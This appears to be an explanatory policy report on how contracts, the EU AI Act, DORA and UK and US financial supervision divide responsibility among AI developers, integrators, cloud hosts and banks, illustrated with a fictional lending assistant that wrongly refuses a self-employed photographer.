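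Insurers can absorb a large loss at one bank, but a fault in a popular model could produce claims from hundreds of clients at once, so their caution is understandable. Others see the risk as a business opportunity. Armilla, for example, has offered policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

For the lending assistant, the integrator's professional liability policy probably matters more than its general liability policy, which mainly covers injury and property damage. A company as large as DXC could pay €600,000 without insurance, but a ten-person consultancy might go bankrupt, especially if it also owed Anthropic an uncapped indemnity. The bank would then bear the full €2 million. Before signing, a bank should ask a small integrator for the policy itself, because a certificate of insurance may not list the exclusions.

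## How AI laws divide duties along the chain

Contracts mostly determine who pays after something goes wrong, while laws can also require each company to act beforehand. The EU's AI Act gives the companies in the chain different roles, each with its own duties. The main American laws on advanced AI cover only developers. The European rules would help a rejected loan applicant more than the American ones, but most of the relevant rules won't apply until December 2027 because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

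### The roles in the AI Act

The Act treats a model separately from the systems that companies build with it. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, a general-purpose model. The European Commission generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, far fewer than training a frontier model requires.

A system has its own provider, the company that develops it or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under the company's own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act has no separate role for integrators, so an integrator's duties depend on what it does in each project.

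Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover consumer loans and mortgages, whether the lender runs the system itself or gets it from another company. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The lending assistant profiles every applicant when it estimates whether they can afford the repayments, so it is high-risk even though a loan officer makes the final decision.

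The credit category excludes fraud detection, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that money-laundering checks usually fall outside it too. Calculations of how much capital a bank needs also fall outside it, unless the bank uses the same system to judge borrowers. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but not claims handling. Much of the work DXC has announced, such as installing updates and speeding up claims, is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act.

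### Who is the provider of the lending assistant?

Who counts as the provider depends on whose name is on the assistant and who last changed it. The table applies the Act's definition of a provider and the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* to the fictional bank.

| What happens | Provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator builds the assistant and supplies it under its own name | Integrator | It developed the system and put it into service |
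| The bank has the assistant built and launches it under the bank's name | Bank | A company that has a system developed for it can be the provider |
| The integrator already sells the assistant, and the bank puts its own name on it | Bank | Rebranding, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| The bank starts using a tool for filing payslips to judge who can afford a loan | Bank | It changed the tool's purpose and made it high-risk |
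| The integrator turns a developer's general chatbot into a lending tool | Integrator | It changed the chatbot's purpose and made it high-risk |
| Either company substantially modifies the assistant after launch | Whichever made the change | Substantial modification |

A bank that puts its logo on the assistant's screen might therefore take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Internal tools often carry no brand, which makes it harder to predict who counts as the provider. The two companies would be wise to agree on this in writing before launch, even though an authority could disagree with them.

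The provider has the most work to do. It has to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. It also has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit systems, no outside body checks this assessment, so an integrator that overlooked self-employed applicants in its tests could overlook them again in its assessment.

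When the provider role passes to another company, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. However, a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses may not be enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category in the first place. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the exclusion fails if the company's marketing promotes those uses.

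The choice of provider also affects who supervises the assistant. Under the July amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If an integrator builds the assistant on Claude, the AI Office supervises Claude while national authorities supervise the assistant. A fault that depends on both could take longer to trace because each authority supervises only one of them.

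### What the developer has to tell the integrator

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document their models for companies that build systems with them. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. Developers may still protect trade secrets.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the usage policy, the number of parameters (the model's weights), the size of input it accepts and information about its training data. The list doesn't include test results, which developers put in a separate file that they must show to authorities on request. An integrator could therefore receive every listed item without learning how often the model misreads a payslip, although a published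 system card may include some test results.

Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the integrator, as provider, to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a part of the system. The July amendments explicitly included AI models among these parts. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. For the lending assistant, it could cover known problems with handwritten invoices, early notice of model changes and continued access to an old version while the integrator tests a new one. A developer's standard terms, which mainly disclaim accuracy, probably wouldn't be enough.

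The cloud host supplies a service used in the assistant, so it needs an agreement with the integrator too. Suppliers of free, open-source components don't need one, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendments also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that fail to make these agreements or refuse to help a new provider. Even a small integrator therefore has reason to expect an answer from a large developer.

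### What the bank has to do

If the integrator is the provider, the bank has the deployer's duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The bank must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure the input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
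- monitor the assistant, and suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the assistant in decisions about them

A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules it already has under financial law. Under another article of the Act, it must also assess how the assistant could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

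The phrase about control matters in the photographer's case. If the integrator wrote the instruction to look at three months of deposits, the bank can argue that it didn't control the input, and the integrator would have to explain why its accuracy tests missed the problem. If the bank asked for three months to save time, the integrator can argue that the bank did control the input. The same uncertainty affects the logs, most of which the integrator holds in this example.

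Real chains are harder to sort into roles than this one. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says they are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the Act's roles. For example, an integrator that also runs the assistant every day does some of what the Act seems to expect of a deployer. The bank remains the deployer because it uses the assistant under its own authority, but it can't monitor much without the integrator's help.

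### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

An integrator may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on extra examples, such as old loan files. This can make the integrator the provider of a new general-purpose model, but only if the change is very large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

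Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The integrator fine-tunes it on a million loan files of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

- The threshold is one-third of 3 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁵ operations.
- The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.
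- The integrator would have to do about 17,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

Developers often keep their training figures secret. If an integrator can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a substitute. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the substitute is one-third of 10²⁵, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The fine-tuning in the example would still be about 5,600 times too small.

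Computing power is only a guide. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. An integrator that becomes a model provider this way has to answer only for its own modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. An integrator can also become the model's provider without doing any training, if it builds the model into a system for the EU market when the developer has explicitly excluded the EU.

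A high threshold makes sense for duties about the model as a whole, but fine-tuning that falls below it can still harm loan applicants. A small amount of fine-tuning on a bank's old decisions could teach the assistant to repeat the bank's past discrimination. Because the integrator would be below the threshold, it would have no duties as a model provider, so protection has to come from the rules for high-risk systems.

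### What applies in December 2026

The EU has postponed those rules. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which the rules will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The amending regulation cites delayed technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities as the reasons. The postponement also covers Articles 25 and 26, which contain the rules on rebranding, written agreements and deployers' duties.

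| Rules | Who has the duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices; support for staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | Apply since February 2, 2025, with two new bans since December 2, 2026 |
| Model documentation and other model duties | Developers | Apply since August 2, 2025; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | Providers and deployers | Apply since August 2, 2026; older systems had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks |
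| Listed high-risk uses, including credit | Providers, deployers and suppliers | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Providers, deployers and suppliers | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The Commission has been able to enforce the developers' duties since August 2, 2026. A developer therefore already has to document its model for the integrator, but the integrator and the bank have no high-risk duties yet.

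Some systems may avoid those duties for longer. The rules will cover a system launched before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the amending regulation, the exemption applies to the design, not to each copy. An integrator could therefore launch the lending assistant at one bank in November 2027 and sell the same design to 20 others the next year, and all 21 copies would be exempt.

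The assistant might not stay exempt for long, because developers keep retiring models. Replacing the model inside it could well count as a significant change, especially if the new one judges applicants differently. A "substantial modification" can also create a new provider. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on when an update counts as one.

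Until December 2027 the photographer has to rely on other laws. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions. A new consumer credit directive, which EU countries were due to apply from November 20, 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender used automated processing to judge their creditworthiness. These laws give her a claim against the bank, but they don't require the integrator to test the assistant before launch.

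### What the American laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they assessed the catastrophic risks of each new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is far more harm than a faulty lending assistant would cause.

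New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended the act to follow California's law closely, but the act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so the new office could in principle learn from its colleagues how a model behaves in a bank, which a regulator that deals only with developers would rarely hear about.

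*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Status | Distinctive feature | Duties for integrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Published safety frameworks | None, unless they train a frontier model |
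| RAISE Act, New York | From January 1, 2027 | Oversight office in the financial regulator | None, unless they train a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | House proposal | No binding federal safety standards | None apparent |
| MONITOR Act | Senate proposal | Government approval before release | None apparent |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for developers | None apparent, but liability could reach them through contracts |

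IBM trains its own models, so the state laws could cover it as a developer if one of those models were large enough. Neither law gives IBM any duties for its work with OpenAI's models.

The SAFE AI Act could change who pays for harm, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would clearly include an agent breaking into another company's computers, but it might not include an income estimate that is too low. Anthropic's standard terms already require partners and customers to cover the company against many outside claims. Unless the final law stopped developers from passing on the cost, an integrator could end up paying when Congress meant the developer to be liable.

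American loan applicants still have some protection, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used AI. But that duty falls on the bank, so the American rules described here do not cover the integrator.

### Should the duties fall on developers or on those who use the model?

The case for regulating developers is that they know how they trained their models, can correct them, and are few enough to supervise. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude, for example, and if a model misreads invoices, its developer can correct it for every bank at once. A regulator can closely watch a handful of frontier developers, but not the roughly 42,000 companies that had registered for Anthropic's partner network by August.

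This argument is strongest for faults in the model and for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, which arise whoever the customer is. It doesn't apply to the integrator's instruction about three months of deposits. If a developer had to answer for every use, it might also demand much more of the bank's customer data.

Supporters of rules for deployers point out that the same model can summarise a newspaper or help to refuse a loan, and only the loan decision needs close supervision. The bank knows its applicants and its lending rules, and its officers can overrule any decision the model drafts. Rules based on use also cover a small model that makes bad credit decisions, which a threshold based on computing power would miss.

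But in practice the bank may have little control. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain beyond which a company can't see. The fictional bank can't see past its integrator. A law that made the bank responsible for everything would punish it for faults it had no way of finding.

Splitting the duties creates a risk that each company assumes another has done the checking. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many didn't see the questions in ethics guidelines as theirs to address. The engineers' work was one component among many, and other people would decide how to use it. The study is small and predates today's agents, but a chain with a developer, a host and an integrator seems likely to make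 this attitude more common.

Assigning narrow tasks instead of general responsibility therefore helps. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the Act's duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. These roles fit the lending example better than the Act's own. Under this division, testing the assistant on self-employed applicants would clearly be the integrator's job.

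The integrator should also have to pass information in both directions, since it is often the only company that deals with both the developer and the bank. If Anthropic warned the integrator that Claude misreads a certain kind of invoice, the integrator would tell every bank whose assistant reads such invoices. If loan officers kept correcting the same figure, the integrator would tell Anthropic. The AI Act will require some of this from December 2027, but the American laws leave it to the companies' contracts.

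## Banking and insurance: outsourcing rules and direct supervision

The AI Act's rules on credit systems won't apply until December 2027, but under an older rule, banks and insurers are already responsible for any work they outsource. Financial supervisors in the EU, the UK and the US all apply some version of this rule. It means a supervisor can question a single company, the bank, about a bad loan decision, whoever wrote the software. The rule works less well when the bank can't inspect what it bought, so the EU and the UK have started to oversee the most important suppliers directly. Neither has yet extended this oversight to Anthropic or OpenAI.

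### The rule applied to the lending assistant

Suppose the fictional bank's supervisor notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled. It will ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank can't just refer the supervisor to the integrator. The bank has to show how it validated the assistant, who approved the instruction to look at three months of deposits, and how often loan officers correct the drafts. If the bank has no such records, that is its own failing, even if the integrator wrote all the software.

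This responsibility is separate from who pays. The invented contract caps the integrator's liability at €600,000, but no contract can limit what a supervisor may demand of the bank. For example, the supervisor can order the bank to stop using the assistant, and the bank can then only try to recover the cost from the integrator.

The rule affects the integrator mainly through its contract with the bank. A bank responsible for the assistant needs the integrator's logs, test results and staff time, and may not get them unless the contract requires the integrator to provide them. Much outsourcing regulation therefore concerns what the contract must contain.

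### What DORA requires of the bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial companies. It covers their use of information and communications technology (ICT), which it defines broadly enough to include access to a language model. The Nordic insurer If, which chose DXC's OASIS platform, falls under DORA, as the fictional bank would. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual report under the law, which attributed a third of ICT failures to suppliers.

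Each financial company must keep a register of its ICT contracts and send it to its supervisor. The integrator would appear in the fictional bank's register as the direct supplier. The cloud host and the developer may not appear, because the bank must list subcontractors only when they underpin a service that supports a "critical or important function".

A function counts as critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the company's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. The bank decides this itself, and the lending assistant is a borderline case. If it stopped working, loan officers could read the applications themselves, which suggests that it isn't critical. But defective performance also counts under DORA, and an assistant that wrongly rejects hundreds of people could put the bank in breach of its legal obligations. A bank that considers only outages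 could easily misclassify the assistant.

The category matters because DORA requires much more of contracts that support critical or important functions:

| Required term | What it could mean for the lending assistant |
|---|---|
| Service levels with precise targets | A minimum number of hours in service, and a maximum rate of bad income estimates if the bank asks for one |
| Access, inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisor | An auditor could read the standing instructions and find the three-month rule |
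| Conditions for subcontracting | The integrator would have to announce a change of developer in advance, and the bank could object |
| Exit with a transition period | The integrator would keep the assistant running while the bank moved to a replacement |

The audit right is probably the most useful of these for the photographer, because someone who read the instructions with wedding photographers in mind would quickly see the problem. But audits are expensive, and an integrator with 50 client banks wouldn't welcome 50 teams of auditors. DORA's detailed rules let banks pool their audits, so several banks with similar assistants could send one team and share its findings.

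Banks and their supervisors find it harder to secure access further down the chain. Under EU subcontracting rules from July 2025, the integrator's contract should give the bank and its supervisor the same inspection rights over important subcontractors as they have over the integrator. But the integrator can pass on only the rights it has obtained, and a small integrator has little chance of persuading a frontier developer to admit a bank's auditors. The European Commission dropped a draft article that would have specified how banks must monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, because it thought the article went beyond what DORA allowed.

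### Which suppliers the EU oversees directly

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, oversee a supplier directly if enough of the financial system depends on it. To choose these suppliers, the authorities started with data from financial companies' registers and then assessed how critical each supplier was, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria for that assessment, including how hard the supplier would be to replace and how far financial companies rely on it, directly or through a subcontract.

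The authorities published the first list, of 19 companies, on November 18, 2025. Of the integrators in this account, Accenture, IBM and TCS are on it, but DXC, Cognizant and HCLTech are not. The list also includes the three main cloud hosts (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft) and other IT service companies such as Capgemini and Kyndryl. The authorities have to update the list every year, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (December 3, 2026) still gave the number as 19, with neither Anthropic nor OpenAI among them.

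Google is a partial exception because it both trains and hosts models, but the list names its European cloud company, not the researchers who build Gemini. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also train models, and they too are listed for their importance as suppliers of computing and IT services.

| Company | EU, under DORA | UK, under the critical third parties regime | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, IBM, TCS | Direct oversight | None | Bank regulators can examine services they perform for banks |
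| DXC, Cognizant, HCLTech | Only through clients' contracts | None | The same |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud hosts | Direct oversight | Direct oversight | The same |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Only through clients' and integrators' contracts | None | Clearest when the bank buys from them directly |

Each listed supplier gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, it can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €550,000 a day, or roughly €100 million over six months.

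The penalty applies when a supplier refuses to cooperate, so a badly designed assistant would not trigger it. A supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and the overseer can then make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. That would hurt every bank that depends on the supplier as well as the supplier itself, so supervisors would presumably hesitate to do this to a company as widely used as Microsoft.

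Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control regulators would gain over cloud providers by listing some of their EU subsidiaries. The list names Amazon's Luxembourg company, for instance, but the engineers who can change the service may work in Seattle.

### What supervisors can't reach without the developer

If TCS sold its planned lending assistant to banks in the EU, the lead overseer could inspect how TCS tests it, who can change its instructions and how quickly TCS tells clients about faults. The overseer could also ask for TCS's contract with Anthropic and whatever Anthropic had told TCS about the model. It couldn't send inspectors to Anthropic on the same terms, because Anthropic isn't on the list.

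How much an inspection covers also depends on which cloud service the bank uses. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an inspection of AWS could cover most of what happens to the bank's data. If it uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, an inspection of Microsoft would cover less, because Anthropic runs Claude there itself. Neither inspection would show how Anthropic decided that a new version was ready for release.

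At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). The officials gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation. If the authorities start the process instead, they have to notify the company and give it six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

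The best argument for designating developers is that hundreds of banks can't each investigate Anthropic, and most would learn little if they tried. One team of inspectors with the power to require answers could do it for all of them. Developers may also prefer dealing with one demanding inspector to answering hundreds of questionnaires.

One argument against designating Anthropic under DORA is that an AI developer is easier to replace than a cloud provider. A programmer can switch an application to a different model in a day, whereas moving a bank's data from one cloud to another can take years. But the bank then has to validate the new model, which takes much longer than a day. The stronger objection is that DORA is about operational resilience, meaning that systems keep running, stay secure and recover from failures. An assistant that runs reliably but underestimates photographers' incomes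 could pass an inspection of its resilience. Designating Anthropic would help with outages and security flaws, but a supervisor concerned about wrongly refused loans would still have to examine the bank's lending.

The registers may also not show how much banks depend on developers. Banks don't have to list the developer behind an assistant they classify as non-critical. If most banks classify their assistants this way, the data that the authorities use to choose critical suppliers will understate the developer's importance. Supervisors could check by asking a sample of banks which model each of their AI systems uses.

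### The UK's critical third parties

The British regime grew out of a 2021 conclusion by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the legal powers in 2023, and the final rules took effect at the start of 2025, but they applied to no companies for 18 months because the Treasury hadn't designated any. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted several British banks, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury still hadn't designated Amazon.

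FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four companies to be overseen: the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on July 13. The companies must submit annual self-assessments, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require scenario tests and order reviews by outside experts.

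In January 2026, the Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, rejected that accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In late November, the list still had only the original four companies. The Treasury has therefore met half of the recommendation, but the list includes no specialist AI developers or integrators.

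### Senior managers and the TSB case

British law also holds individual managers responsible for outsourcing. A bank must name a senior manager for each main area, including technology, and regulators can fine that manager if the bank breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In April 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform that Sabis, a technology company in the same banking group, had built and would run. Sabis relied on dozens of subcontractors. The move locked many customers out of their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly.

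Abarca's mistake was, in part, to rely on assurances from Sabis without adequately checking their basis. A manager who approves a lending assistant because the integrator has a high partner tier and an ISO certificate would be in a similar position. Abarca's fine was much smaller than the bank's, but the threat of a personal fine gives the responsible manager a strong reason to ask for the assistant's error rate.

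### Diligenta's two roles

TSB and Sabis belonged to one group, as do Diligenta and its parent, TCS. Diligenta administers life insurance and pension policies, mostly for insurers that have outsourced the work. An insurer may therefore hire Diligenta, which uses TCS technology built on Claude. The insurer remains responsible for its policyholders. Diligenta is responsible to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for its own regulated work, even if its parent supplies the software.

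This gives the FCA an unusually good view of an integrator, because it can question Diligenta's managers, ask for records of how the company tests Claude and follow up complaints. But a subsidiary may find it difficult to reject its parent's product. A Diligenta manager who thinks Claude isn't ready may have to say so to the parent company, which has announced the project. The insurers that hired Diligenta can object more freely, and their contracts should let them see the test results.

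TCS is on the EU's list but not the UK's, even though many British policyholders depend on its subsidiary. RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight* describes an agreement between British and EU authorities to share information about critical suppliers, so an EU inspection of TCS might eventually help the FCA.

### The American approach

The United States has no public list of critical technology suppliers. Its bank regulators rely instead on guidance to banks and on an old power to examine the companies that work for those banks.

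In June 2023, three federal agencies issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with other companies. It covers each relationship from planning and choosing a supplier to the contract, monitoring and termination. As under DORA, the bank remains responsible for outsourced work and should consider important subcontractors. But because this is guidance, it doesn't require specific contract terms as DORA does.

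The older power comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to do certain work, such as bookkeeping or statistical processing, regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The power covers integrators on neither European list, such as DXC and Cognizant, when they do such work for banks. Regulators give their reports to the supplier's client banks but don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has examined an AI system.

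It is less clear whether the power extends to Anthropic when an integrator buys Claude and the bank has no contract with Anthropic. The Act concerns services performed for a bank, and a developer might argue that it performs its services for the integrator. That argument would be much weaker if the bank bought directly from the developer.

These powers cover banks but not insurers, which state regulators supervise. In December 2023, the association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, and many states have since issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, insurers should vet their AI suppliers and seek audit rights in their contracts, which matters to American insurers that use DXC's platforms.

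### Model-risk guidance and its gap

Banks have used statistical models to decide on loans for decades, and regulators have long expected them to test and document these models and have somebody independent challenge them, a practice called model-risk management. American banks followed a single document on this from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when regulators replaced it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as risk-based.

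The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). It still covers other AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

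The guidance would apply if an American bank estimated income with a simple statistical formula, but not if it replaced the formula with Claude, which is much harder to explain and test. The bank would still have to obey fair-lending law and manage its suppliers, but it would have no agreed standard for validating the lending assistant.

One sensible reason for the exclusion is that the agencies wrote the old rules for models whose variables a bank can list and whose formula it can often inspect, and a bank can't do either with Claude. Detailed guidance written in April might also have been out of date by December. However, the agencies could have kept the general principles, such as independent testing, and left out the details. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI, and that they won't criticise a bank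 merely for departing from the guidance. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a mid-sized bank might have largely ignored it anyway.

In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general were urging Congress to regulate more, while the agencies were moving in the opposite direction.

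The UK kept its model-risk principles general and applies them to AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms called the principles pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Firms have an interest in avoiding more rules, but the comments suggest that general principles haven't stopped them from using AI. Singapore's central bank went further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly include generative AI and agents. A bank would have to keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess the risk of each, so the lending assistant would fall within the guidelines from the start.

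### How many suppliers do financial firms share?

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on October 26, 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied, of which 105 answered the full set of questions. Of all respondents, 86 percent used AI. Of the 105, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could act broadly on their own. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, so an assistant that drafts recommendations for a loan officer is closer to current practice than one that decides alone.

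Other companies supplied 39 percent of the AI systems in the survey, but 53 percent of those that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent in 2024. The three largest suppliers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79 percent of firms' relationships with such suppliers. In 2024, their share was 73 percent, and the three largest suppliers of models had 44 percent, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Different firms answered in different years, so the changes are less reliable than the levels. The share for models may also be too low if some firms named the integrator that sold them a system instead of its developer.

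The survey also gives reason for concern about the rule that banks stay responsible. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77 percent for those they built. Most relied on their contracts and on assurances from the supplier, as TSB did. More than half found it difficult to apply model-risk principles to suppliers' models, so the praise for those principles at the roundtables seems somewhat overstated. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40 percent of respondents, and 63 percent expected it to be one within three years.

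International figures are harder to compare. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data on it. Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

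### Why different integrators can fail together

A bank can be exposed to this concentration even if it chooses a different integrator from its competitors. Suppose five integrators each serve four of 20 banks, and four of the integrators build on Claude. Then 80 percent of the banks depend on Claude, although each integrator serves only 20 percent of them.

Some invented probabilities illustrate the risk of relying on one model. If each of the four integrators has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious outage on a given day, and these outages are independent, the chance that all four fail on the same day is 1 in 100 million. If all four depend on Claude, and Claude has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage on a given day, the chance that they fail together rises to about 1 in 1,000. Sharing the model makes a joint failure about 100,000 times as likely, even though Claude fails a tenth as often as each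 integrator.

A developer can also affect every integrator at once by retiring a model, tightening a classifier or changing its terms, as Anthropic did in June when it restricted zero data retention. Such changes can be harder to notice than an outage. Using several cloud hosts helps if one host's data centre fails, but not if the problem is in the model or the developer's rules.

A shared error of judgement is harder to detect and may be worse for the photographer. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants like her. The chance that all three refuse her is 0.1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent if their assistants all misread her invoices in the same way. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so no bank could discover the difference by checking only its own files. In practice the chance would be somewhere in between, since each integrator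 writes its own instructions.

Integrators can create shared faults too. Anthropic says TCS engineers will add reusable skills and plugins to Claude Code, starting with ones for claims adjudication and lending advisory. A mistake in one of these components could reach every client that uses it, and perhaps the clients of other integrators that adopt it. However, a component that many clients use may get better testing than one written for a single bank.

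A supervisor that collects data from many banks is well placed to look for these patterns. It could give several banks' assistants the same fictional loan applications and see whether they make the same mistakes, without asking anyone to reveal customer data.

### What exit plans can achieve

DORA requires a documented and tested exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. For the lending assistant, exit could mean replacing the integrator, replacing the model or going back to manual work.

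Replacing the integrator is likely to take longest because its staff know the bank's old systems. This makes the transition period in the contract valuable, though it may not help if the integrator goes bankrupt. The bank should also own copies of the standing instructions, test files and logs, or the new integrator will have to start again. A client might want to leave even when nothing has broken, for example because of the possible sale of DXC's insurance software business.

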